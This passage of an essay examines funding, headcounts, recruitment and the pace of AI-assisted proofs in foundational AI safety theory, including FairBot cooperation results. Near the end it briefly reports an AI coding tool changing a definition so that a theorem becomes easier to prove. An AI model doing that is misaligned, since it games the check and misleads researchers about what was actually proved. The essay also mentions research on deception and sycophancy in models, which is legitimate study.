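| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
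| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $0 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $79,000 |

The third column comes from a simulated evaluator that averages the real evaluators' opinions. A third track, for fairness, gave these applicants nothing.

The Eisenstat Research Program, built around one researcher's ideas, received more than AFFINE and CORAL combined, perhaps because the evaluators thought its research was better or because it asked for more. A small group's funding can also depend heavily on a few people's opinions. AFFINE's algorithm project received $64,000 from the three evaluators in the freedom track and nothing from the six in the main track, who included Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. With slightly different evaluators, it might have had almost no money.

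In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $203,000 for AFFINE's technical research. Some of the money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By then AFFINE was also teaching. It advertised a seminar near Prague from 28 April to 28 May, and thirty people took part. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors.

*AFFINE a retrospective*, written by the organisers, blames funders and training programmes for wanting visible results within months. The organisers argue that in a field without agreed foundations, researchers can only get results that quickly by accepting somebody's framework too early. They say they told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled that halfway through, the organisers made everybody stop because too many people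 were trying to produce something to show. If people behave like this even when they don't have to deliver results, secure positions might not immediately change what researchers work on.

Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 on whether they would recommend it, and a month later were still in touch with an average of about seven people from it. These are good signs for building a community, but the organisers warn against reading much into the numbers, and it is too early to know whether any participant will produce good theory.

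The organisers' funding is no more secure than that of the researchers they want to help. Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* is an appeal for enough money to pay three people the minimum wage for two months while they prepare the next seminar and try to fund it, including by writing better funding pitches. They hope eventually to build a hub that supports several research organisations, which is close to what the former MIRI researchers needed in 2024.

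### Timaeus and the Alignment Research Center

Timaeus and the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can test some of their ideas on trained neural networks. In one application of singular learning theory, Timaeus studies a network somewhat as a physicist studies a material. Researchers change the training data slightly, for example by adding more computer code, and estimate how much each part of the network would respond. Parts that respond in similar ways probably do related jobs. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, two of Timaeus's founders, worked with Pathak and others to test this method on a small language model, and found that it could pick out groups of components that other researchers had already identified. ML Anthology lists their paper among those of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

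That is a useful check on the method, but it is still far from the safety evaluations Timaeus hoped for and from predicting how a large model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

Timaeus has had more money than CORAL. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for its operating expenses, totalling $1,557,000, which would have paid for almost four years of CORAL at the rate Kosoy reported, though a larger organisation would spend it faster. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $276,000 includes $206,000 promised as a match for other people's donations, so Timaeus had to raise more money to collect that part.

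Early support seems to have attracted more. Manifund gives some people budgets to distribute as they see fit, and believes that public comments by two of them, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund has an interest in saying so, but it makes sense that evaluators who can't follow the mathematics would rely on the opinion of someone who can. Small differences in early reputation could then lead to large differences in funding. Hoogland and Murfet later helped found Resolution, whose $160 million grant is about 100 times what Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus.

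ARC's theory team has worked on heuristic arguments since 2022, but still has no general method that works on large networks. Paul Christiano left in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and the research continued under Jacob Hilton. The same year, Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested several ways of estimating how often small language models produce a particular rare output. The methods closest to ARC's theory, which extrapolate from activity inside the model, did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, an established technique that concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause the output. ARC was therefore able to test an early version of its idea against a standard method within two years, and researchers in agent foundations lack that kind of feedback.

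### What might explain the differences

Experimental work probably helps a group persuade funders, since people who can't judge a proof can still see whether a tool works. That fits the larger sums Timaeus received. Kosoy seems to see the value of experiments too, and told Petillo she hoped to create an experimental group to work closely with her. But CORAL published a series of theorems without one, so experiments aren't necessary for steady mathematical progress. Timaeus also had an advantage unrelated to experiments. Sumio Watanabe had already developed singular learning theory, while Kosoy and Appel first had to come up with most of their own definitions.

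The effect of stable funding is harder to judge, because none of these groups clearly had it. CORAL kept going for years on short grants, and with a ten-year endowment it might have achieved twice as much, or about the same. MIRI's theorists had permanent posts and produced logical induction, but Scott Garrabrant found it within months of joining, so the length of his contract can't have mattered much to that result.

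A shared agenda fits the differences somewhat better. CORAL, Timaeus and ARC each started with a programme and then looked for people who wanted to work on it. AFFINE started with people who had just lost their employer and had no common programme, and it has done more as a place to teach and meet than as a research group. But agreement may be a result of success, because researchers with a promising idea attract people who agree with them, while those still looking for one have less to agree on.

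Five cases are too few to show which of these matters most, especially since they differ in several ways at once. Most of the accounts come from people who were asking for money or reporting to donors. They chose which results to mention and rarely said how many hours they spent on fundraising. The sample also leaves out theorists who ran out of money and took other jobs, whose experience would be the most useful for understanding insecure funding.

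The groups also overlap. Pathak co-authored work with the founders of Timaeus before publishing from CORAL. Demski mentored Rapoport in 2025, and a year later Rapoport led the team that built the infra-Bayesian agent. A theorist trained in one group can produce results in another, so some of one group's apparent success may be due to funding given to another.

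## Counts of researchers, newcomers and money

The small groups contain only some of the field's theorists. The rest are hard to count because many work alone and some people who do relevant mathematics wouldn't call it AI safety.

### How many theorists there are

Adding up the staff of the field's organisations gave about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2025, compared with an estimate of 300 in 2022. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

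Only 12 of the 620, or about 2% of the technical field, were theorists. The list had eight people in agent foundations (five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal) and four at ARC. It classed Timaeus as interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Counting Timaeus's eight people as theorists raises the share to just over 3%.

These numbers are rough because they came from web searches and organisations' websites. One organisation appeared twice, with ten people in one entry and 40 in the other. The list gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI ten technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at about 18 and thought the list missed many academics who work on safety without calling it that. The list also left out John Wentworth, James Payor and Sam Eisenstat, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for the work of all three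 in 2025.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts people by research agenda instead of by employer. Its compilers spent about two hours on each agenda, looked through papers and posts from the year to 30 November 2025, and asked 50 researchers for a quick check of the parts they knew. They give these estimates for theory:

| Line of work | Full-time equivalents |
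|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety method works if it has enough data, training and so on) | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's programme) | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions (how agents form concepts, and when one agent can translate another's) | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents (whether an agent that modifies itself keeps its goals) | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory (formal models of tendencies such as seeking power) | 1–10 |
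| Other work on corrigibility | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces (describing an AI's goals in a way that doesn't depend on its hardware) | 1–10 |

The total is somewhere between 14 and 73, but it could be too high or too low. Wentworth is counted under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory, and some of the work on corrigibility isn't mathematical. But agent foundations as a whole has an entry with no estimate, and singular learning theory isn't in the theory part of the review. Arb Research also acknowledges that the review mostly captures work already clear enough to write a paper about, so it must leave out some theorists who are still looking for a definition.

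Theorists probably made up around 5% of technical AI safety researchers in 2025, though this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It starts with the 20 people at organisations. Going by Arb Research's figures, another 5–10 probably work on asymptotic guarantees, mostly at UK AISI, and the list might have missed 15 or 20 independent researchers and academics. This makes about 45 theorists in a technical field of about 650, or 7%. If the field is really twice as large, and few of the missing people are theorists, the share is about 3.5%. The narrowest definition of theory and the larger field give 1%, while the top of Arb Research's range and the smaller field give 12%.

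Critical mass may depend more on the number of people on each agenda than on the total. If 45 theorists were spread evenly over eight agendas, each agenda would have five or six. The departure of a few people could then end an agenda, as happened to MIRI's work on machine-learning systems in 2017. However, listing agendas separately in a review may make the researchers seem more divided than they are. Arb Research's review ends with a passage by Abram Demski, who felt for a decade that research partners in AI safety slowly drifted apart, but recently found that he and his usual colleagues had arrived at "a shared space".

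The field as a whole has been growing by about 20% a year. If theory kept pace, 45 people in 2025 would become about 110 by 2030. Resolution could increase the number much sooner, since it planned to have the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. If half of them did theory, it would add 20–40 theorists, and 40 would nearly double the 2025 number. Some of those hires would only be changing employers, though, as Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet did.

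### How much money theory gets

These reviews don't contain enough information to calculate theory's share of the money, and Arb Research doesn't compile funding figures. The cost of employing theorists gives a rough idea. CORAL spent about $400,000 in a year when it had two researchers, or about $200,000 each. At that rate, 45 theorists would cost about $9 million a year. Other safety researchers probably cost more, because they use more computing and many work for AI companies. If they cost twice as much on average, a group with 7% of the people would have less than 4% of the money.

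Resolution's $160 million grant would pay for those 45 theorists for almost 18 years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations for seven theory applicants came to about $1.7 million, enough to employ eight or nine people for a year. Most of the grant money belongs to Resolution, which doesn't only do theory, so the total across all grants could make theory look better funded than it is. An independent researcher in agent foundations can't spend any of Resolution's money without getting a job there or persuading it to share.

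### Recruiting mathematicians

The organisation Iliad runs the main conferences on mathematics for alignment, which began in the summer of 2024. Udell and colleagues planned for 150–200 people at the third, in Berkeley in August 2026. That is at least four times as many as they expected at the agent foundations conference in March. Tickets were free, and participants could propose and lead their own sessions. Most attendees are probably not foundational theorists in the sense used here, because the programme also covers subjects such as scalable oversight.

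In April 2026 Iliad also began running month-long Intensives that introduce newcomers to technical alignment, including learning theory, interpretability, agent foundations and debate. Udell and colleagues announced a three-month Fellowship of mentored research. They want the kind of people who would do a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but don't require the degree. Someone who does very well in an Intensive may go on to the Fellowship.

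These programmes expanded quickly. Iliad announced six Intensives for 2026 and five groups of fellows starting between June and December. Iliad (2026) said it added the last three groups because of short timelines and the number and quality of its applicants. It therefore doesn't seem to be short of suitable people, at least at this stage.

Training theorists is also cheap compared with employing them. Udell and colleagues offered each participant in the autumn Intensives $5,000 for travel and housing, and each fellow starting in September $6,000 a month. Somebody who did both would receive about $23,000. CORAL's yearly spending would cover these allowances for 17 people, though Iliad also has other costs, such as offices and teaching. If funders pay for many more course places than jobs, most of the new theorists will have to find other work.

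The future size of the field depends heavily on how many fellows stay on as theorists, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of the five groups has 15 fellows who finish each year, 75 in total, and 20% of established theorists leave the field every year. If one fellow in ten stays on as a theorist, the field will eventually settle at about 38 people, fewer than it probably has now. If half of them stay, it will settle at about 188. The fellows would also need mentors. With 45 established theorists and 75 fellows, each theorist would have to mentor one or two people a year, which would take time from their own research.

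It is too early to know how many of Iliad's participants will stay for several years, because the first Intensive was only in April 2026 and the first Fellowship was due to finish in August. Some participants may also do well in alignment without becoming theorists. An excellent mathematician who learns about interpretability might reasonably take a job at an AI company, which could be good for safety but wouldn't contribute to theoretical problems such as defining "agent".

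Lionel Levine is trying to recruit mathematicians who may never take a course or change jobs. *Math for AI Safety*, from September 2026, has a section for each of several mathematical fields, so that a probabilist or an algebraist can easily find the relevant problems. Each section ends with at least one open problem that a working mathematician can attempt without experience in AI safety. An online repository collects these problems, along with manuscripts and research agendas. Levine describes the people who take up such problems as "civic" mathematicians, who choose theorems for the good they might do, whereas "artisanal" mathematicians value a theorem for its beauty and the understanding it gives.

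One of them is the open question of how long a search two programs need before they can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Answering it requires working out how much Löb's theorem can lengthen a proof. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak logical system, writing code that searches for short proofs, and recording the smallest search limit at which the programs cooperate. A mathematician could do this in spare evenings. Other researchers have already written such cooperation proofs in the proof checker Lean, so newcomers might be able to check some of their own results without a mentor.

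This avoids some of the risk of joining a small field. In the model where 20 mathematicians wait for one another, each has to give up something to join, but a professor who works on one of Levine's problems and gets nowhere loses only some time and still has a job. Tenured mathematicians also have secure positions that don't depend on one funder's opinion of the subject, which most theorists in AI safety lack.

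The risk is greater for mathematicians without tenure, because their departments may not count the work as mathematics. Levine writes that mathematicians have marginalised themselves before by treating cryptography, computational complexity and mathematical statistics as outside their field, and hopes they won't do the same with AI safety. If hiring committees counted AI safety theory as mathematics, ordinary posts in mathematics departments could support a good deal of foundational work at no cost to AI safety funders. Until then, a young mathematician might be wise to publish in a more established area first.

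### What a grant requires

UK AISI's Alignment Project shows what researchers could get from a large public fund after such a programme. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and has sixteen backers, including ARIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the terms, which look like this beside Iliad's:

| Support | Amount | Usual length | What can follow |
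|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive, autumn 2026 | $5,000 in total for travel and housing | 3–4 weeks | Possible place on the Fellowship |
| Iliad Fellowship, September 2026 | $6,000 a month for travel and housing | 3 months | No promised post |
| Alignment Project, when UK AISI pays directly | £50,000 to £1 million | 4–6 months | More money possible but not guaranteed |
| Alignment Project in general | £50,000 to £1 million, occasionally more | 6–24 months | More money possible but not guaranteed |

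None of these is a secure position. Even two years is short for foundational theory, since Alex Altair worked for more than three without reaching a theory that made strong claims. Longer grants also improve a theorist's chance of staying funded. If a theorist needs ten years and has an 80% chance of renewal each time, one-year grants require nine renewals, and the chance of getting them all is about 13%. The chance rises to 41% with two-year grants and 80% with five-year grants.

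Recipients of Alignment Project grants have to show results long before two years are up. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, and only after the recipient reports on agreed milestones. In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance. If a team can't finish its project, UK AISI reviews what happened, and unless there are good reasons, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. A university can pay salaries while it waits to be reimbursed, but a group with as little money as AFFINE would find this hard.

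The money also goes to organisations rather than individuals. A lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. This rules out most doctoral students and anyone who has just finished a fellowship and has no job. They can still take part as collaborators or as consultants paid by the host. If the lead applicant moves to another university, UK AISI ends the agreement.

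These rules favour people who already have permanent jobs. A professor can use a grant to pay for some research time and perhaps an assistant, then go back to normal duties when the grant ends. Even hiring the assistant might be difficult, because UK AISI wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. One applicant asked whether it was sensible to budget for postdocs, since they take time to recruit.

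UK AISI says it has no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick results and long-term ones. It also actively invites theoretical work through *Learning Theory*, a long list of problems, several of which come directly from the agendas in this field. One is to find a way of describing hypotheses that gives more weight to simple ones, as AIXI does, but lets a computer find the best plan reasonably quickly. The list cites Vanessa Kosoy's work as a starting point. Another is to determine whether the learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, can predict when a model is about to become less honest during training. A third is to determine whether theorists can tell when training on debate has got close enough to an equilibrium for the safety proofs to apply.

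The conditions for a grant suit some kinds of theory better than others. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a proposal should have "clear, tangible outputs", a realistic plan for the time and money available, and an approach that goes beyond incremental improvement. Reviewers also consider the team's record. Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak's search for a fast learning algorithm could probably have met these conditions, because they could say in advance what they hoped to prove. Promising a definition of corrigibility by a set date is much harder. A theorist working on that could propose a smaller, more certain result, but reviewers might call it incremental.

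Researchers can't rely on this fund for long, either. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other grants to academics. Theorists who had prepared for the second round may have had to start again with a different funder.

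### Whether money is the limit

Some theorists and their supporters think that grantmakers favour applied work and can't judge theory. AFFINE's organisers complain that funders want visible results within months, and John Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob shows how such a preference could gradually change who stays in the field. A grantmaker could reply that the shortage of good proposals, and of organisations able to employ people and manage a grant, is a bigger problem than money.

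The Alignment Project's figures partly support both sides. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It therefore rejected about seven in eight at the first stage, which fits the grantmakers' view, although reviewers may have failed to recognise some good theory among them. It funded about 60% of the shortlisted applications.

The size of the fund is more informative. It grew from £15 million to £27 million, an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 of them. Unless UK AISI lowered its standards to spend the extra money, almost half of the successful proposals were good enough to fund but beyond the original budget. Money was therefore a limit for alignment research in general in 2025. This may not be true of foundational theory, because the total doesn't show how many of the 60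 projects belong to it.

Theory groups' records suggest that people and organisations are scarce as well. MIRI couldn't fill its postdoctoral post in time in 2016, and Kosoy has found it hard to recruit. In the summer of 2024, MIRI's former agent foundations team had no organisation of its own, so a funder who wanted to give it five years of support would have had trouble finding anyone to send the money to.

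But a shortage of money can cause a shortage of organisations. Somebody has to register the charity, keep the accounts and write the applications, and few people can do that for a year without pay. Kosoy might also find it easier to recruit if she could offer five years instead of one. If so, funders who wait for strong organisations and excellent candidates may wait a long time, because their own short grants are part of what keeps both from appearing.

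The complaint that grantmakers can't judge theory is at least partly right, though this isn't their fault. Each agenda has only five or six people, so almost everyone who understands a proposal in detail is the applicant's colleague or rival. UK AISI gives each shortlisted applicant an expert who helps improve the proposal, but keeps that expert off the final panel so that nobody argues for a project they helped write. This precaution is sensible, but in a field this small it may exclude the only person who could follow the mathematics.

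Careful review is expensive relative to the size of a small grant. If an expert who costs $200,000 a year spends two weeks on a proposal, the review costs nearly $8,000, which is less than 1% of a $1 million grant but almost 8% of a $100,000 one. Most of the proposals that experts read will also be unsuccessful. Grantmakers therefore have good reason to rely on an applicant's reputation or on easily understood results, which favours established researchers and experimental work.

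In 2025, two groups of evaluators made very different decisions about AFFINE's algorithm project. Even if every grantmaker understood the mathematics, theorists might still face very different decisions from one year to the next.

Funders could settle part of this argument by publishing more about their decisions. UK AISI turned down 41 of the proposals it had shortlisted, and it knows why. If it published how many of the 41 were for theoretical work, and how many it would have funded with more money, people could see whether theorists lose out because of their ideas, their lack of an organisation or the size of the budget.

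## How long mathematical results take, with and without AI

Thirteen years have passed since MIRI turned to mathematics. Whether that is a long time depends on how long mathematical results usually take.

### The half-life of a conjecture

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, tried to measure how long mathematical results take. In 2014 the group collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled. It updated the list in 2020.

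Leaving out the conjectures that were still open would make mathematicians look faster than they are, so the group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An open conjecture counts as unsolved for as long as it has existed and then drops out of the calculation. Suppose mathematicians settle one of ten conjectures after 20 years, and three others are 30 years old and still open. If they settle one of the remaining six after 50 years, the estimated share still open after 50 years is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75%.

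In the real data, the share of conjectures still open closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about 6 out of 100 new conjectures in the first ten years. After 117 years, 50 would still be open, and after 234 years, 25. The curve also implies that a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be settled in the next decade as a new one.

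If theorists solved problems in agent foundations at this rate, those who started with a list in 2014 would have solved about 7% of it by now. They would solve about 8% of the rest by 2040, Ege Erdil's median date for full automation. On this comparison, the slow progress needs no special explanation.

The comparison is rough, though. Bergal warns that people may forget old conjectures that nobody has solved, which would make the half-life look too short. Harder conjectures may also become more famous, which would make the half-life look too long. Very recent solutions may be easier to remember, and there are few data points for the last hundred years.

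For foundational theory, I suspect fame matters most.

Most theorems have no Wikipedia page, and many take months to prove. Scott Garrabrant needed about six months for logical induction, and Vanessa Kosoy proved her √*T* bound about four years after introducing infra-Bayesianism. The curve also does not account for effort, so a conjecture that one person looks at once every ten years counts the same as one that a hundred people work on. It measures time only from when somebody states the conjecture, but theorists in agent foundations spend much of their time looking for something precise enough to state.

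### Twelve years of FairBot

Work on programs that cooperate by proof shows how research can progress once someone states a problem precisely. Levine traces the subject to J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, who studied a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code. Tennenholtz's program cooperated only with an exact copy of itself, so adding a harmless comment to one copy would make both defect.

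*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four others, removed this weakness. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and sometimes even if they use different formal systems. As long as FairBot's formal system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. The simplest version of the main proof is two sentences long, because the hard part is a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955. But FairBot searches through proofs of any length, so it searches forever if no proof exists.

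Two years later, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gave FairBot a limit of *k* symbols per proof. If *k* is large enough, two such programs cooperate, though one might expect each to wait for the other, run out of proofs to try, and defect. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face the question of what the programs would do without hints, and all of them, Critch included, got it wrong at first. Löb's argument relies on proofs about a formal system's own proofs, and these must also fit within the limit, so Critch needed a new version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. The result applies to a class of programs that cooperate when they find a short enough proof, even if the programs are not identical.

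Critch's theorem appeared in a journal in 2019, and in 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a set of open problems about such programs. In July 2026, seven years after the proof was published, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in it while checking a list of problems for Levine, and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that month.

In November, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalized the theory in the proof checker Lean, using one specific formal system. Earlier research had assumed that the work such a system needs to check its own proofs is proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this work grows no faster than the 16th power of the length, which is enough. That step took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. AI agents wrote most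 of the Lean in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure.

They also settled one of the 2022 problems, which was to determine what happens when FairBot plays against its mirror image, a program that defects if it can prove its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs do opposite things. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates.

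Another of their results shows how a definition can go wrong. The 2022 paper described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect", and gave an example in which the program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. In fact, the program always defects when its proof limit is large enough. If it can prove that it will defect, it can also prove the "if" statement, because the condition is false, and so it defects. By Löb's theorem, this implication is enough to guarantee a proof that the program will defect, whatever the opponent does.

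Duclaux and colleagues worked out 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on the open question of whether a formal system can prove, in about *n* symbols, that no proof of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. A program may need such a proof to establish that its opponent's search will fail.

Another open question is how large the limit must be for two FairBots to cooperate. The proofs show that some threshold exists, but not what it is. A threshold of 10^100 symbols would rule out cooperation on any physical computer. Even with a low threshold, FairBot would be impractical if it had to try every proof, because with only ten different symbols there are 10^1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols.

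In twelve years, the theory has gone from proofs of unlimited length to a checked theorem about proofs of limited length, though no one has yet given a number for the limit. I think this history partly supports the view that the field has too few people. The argument for the mirror image is short, and someone might have found it in 2022 if more people had been looking. Few theorists could have spared the time to write 159,000 lines of Lean by hand. But the open question about contradictions belongs to logic in general, and logicians have known partial results about it since at least the 1980s, so more AI safety theorists might not have settled it.

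### The proofs of 2026

AI Impacts last updated its list in 2020, and its curve no longer seems to describe famous conjectures.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars in 2000. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years.

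On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and the value of one determines the only allowed value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where every assignment breaks nearly all of them. The result implies that even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard for many practical optimisation problems.

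A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859.

These three solutions came within three months, which is unusually fast. If 100 conjectures like those in Bergal's sample were open at the start of 2026, the old curve would predict about 0.6 solutions that year and about a 2% chance of three or more.

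AI has also produced less famous results. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three problems that Paul Erdős had posed. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a more controlled test, First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but never posted online. Experts refereed the attempts of four AI systems that used models available in late May. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, typically for tens to hundreds of dollars each.

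In all of these cases, people had stated the problem precisely before AI solved it. First Proof tested only proofs, and its organisers had no concrete plan for measuring whether AI can come up with useful definitions or frameworks. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues that the barrier is often just asking the right question. After the announcement, two other models proved one of Astra's ten results in an ordinary chat window.

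It is also unclear how much of the direction for the Navier–Stokes proof came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours leave out some of the time it took to find a promising approach. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with much help from AI, that blow-up can happen with no outside force.

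The division of labour is clearer in a smaller project, *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026). AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper and wrote the Lean code. The author chose the questions and research directions and decided which results to keep.

Even when AI speeds up proofs, the work that follows may stay slow. Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, with correct ones accumulating faster than people can understand them. He says other mathematicians still have to absorb a result and rework it until it belongs in the textbooks, and he thinks this last stage is the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest to speed up with AI. Safety engineers might not need to wait for that, since they can rely on a checked theorem without following its proof. But they would still have to understand its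 definitions and assumptions well enough to know whether it applies to their system.

### AI in foundational theory

AI's known contributions to foundational theory are much smaller than these proofs. Apart from the work on FairBot, the clearest example is the better regret bound that GPT-6 Astra found for Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak. In both cases, people had already come up with the main definitions.

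More results may come from Levine's Math for AI Safety repository. AI helped write the problems and some of the solutions. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Anthropic's model Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then asked Sol to check whether each one was really open, clearly stated and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for the repository's main list. AI can generate questions very quickly, but it is much harder to check whether the answers would make anyone safer.

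Mario Brčić maintains the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and includes verdicts on proposed solutions to problems in the repository. A. M. Berns's Lean library on formalised agent foundations covers programs, like the original FairBot, that have no limit on proof length. Checking an old theorem makes it safer to build on and sometimes turns up a mistake, but it is different from proving something new about agents.

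Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether the definitions mean what people intended. Levine gives the example of a tool that produces a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes the same point about proofs of safety, which depend on the definition of a violation. If the definition leaves out a kind of harm, a system can cause that harm without contradicting the proof.

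A mathematician who had completed MATS proposed one remedy in a Manifund funding application, *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*. The applicant planned to write the definitions and theorem statements by hand, drawing on work by Kosoy, John Wentworth and others, and leave most of the proofs to AI. The applicant had already seen an AI coding tool occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The application asked for $7,000 to $30,000, and its page shows no bids. The applicant acknowledged that theoretical AI safety is currently held back more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than of proofs. If that is right, faster proofs will help less in AI safety theory than in most of mathematics.

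### Choosing definitions and directions

AI can already do some alignment research when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the agents could test each idea by checking whether a score improved, and nobody has such a score for definitions of "agent".

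Judging which research is worth doing seems harder for AI. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reported a November rerun with newer models, in which two scored near chance and Astra scored below it. On this test at least, the progress that produced the year's famous proofs did not improve judgement about safety research.

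I wouldn't put too much weight on these numbers. Sixty per cent of 92 is about 55 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The labels are also opinions about proposals, not records of which research turned out to be useful. If Wentworth is right that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, a model with excellent judgement might often disagree with the experts. But agreeing with them no more often than chance wouldn't show that a model has better judgement.

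The best evidence that AI can do more than combine known techniques is AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. According to Physics World, mathematicians sometimes have to invent new structures or tools to solve a problem, as Andrew Wiles did for Fermat's Last Theorem. Theorists in agent foundations are also trying, at least in part, to invent mathematical objects.

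Researchers agree that the test of a new construction for the Unique Games Conjecture is whether it helps to prove the conjecture, but they have no agreed test for a definition of "agent".

But the difference may be smaller than it looks, because precise problems can also lead to definitions, as they did with Alan Turing's definition of computation and Garrabrant's definition of a logical inductor. If theorists can write down the requirements for a good definition of corrigibility, AI agents could search for one that meets them. Theorists would still need judgement to choose the requirements, but this might take much less time than finding the definition themselves.

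Fast proofs could also help people discard bad definitions sooner. The program that always defects doesn't behave as described, for example, but it took four years for someone to publish a proof. A theorist who can ask AI to work out a definition's consequences might find a mistake like that in an afternoon and try again. This could considerably shorten the search for a good definition, especially for researchers with few colleagues to check their work. AI would be less useful if the theorist didn't know which consequences to look for.

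Levine's list includes a problem that could test how well AI handles definitions. Some simple networks learn in stages, and in each stage the error hardly changes for a long time (a plateau) and then drops suddenly. The usual definition of the learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, works only at a local minimum of the error, but on a plateau the error can still fall in some directions. Levine asks for a definition that also works on plateaus, and then for a proof or disproof of the claim that the new quantity rises each time the error drops.

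Levine suggests a candidate definition and a quick way to begin by running an existing estimator on a simulated network. If an AI only settled the question for that definition, it would be doing the kind of work AI already does well. It would be more telling if an AI rejected Levine's definition and found a better one that researchers then started using for their own problems.

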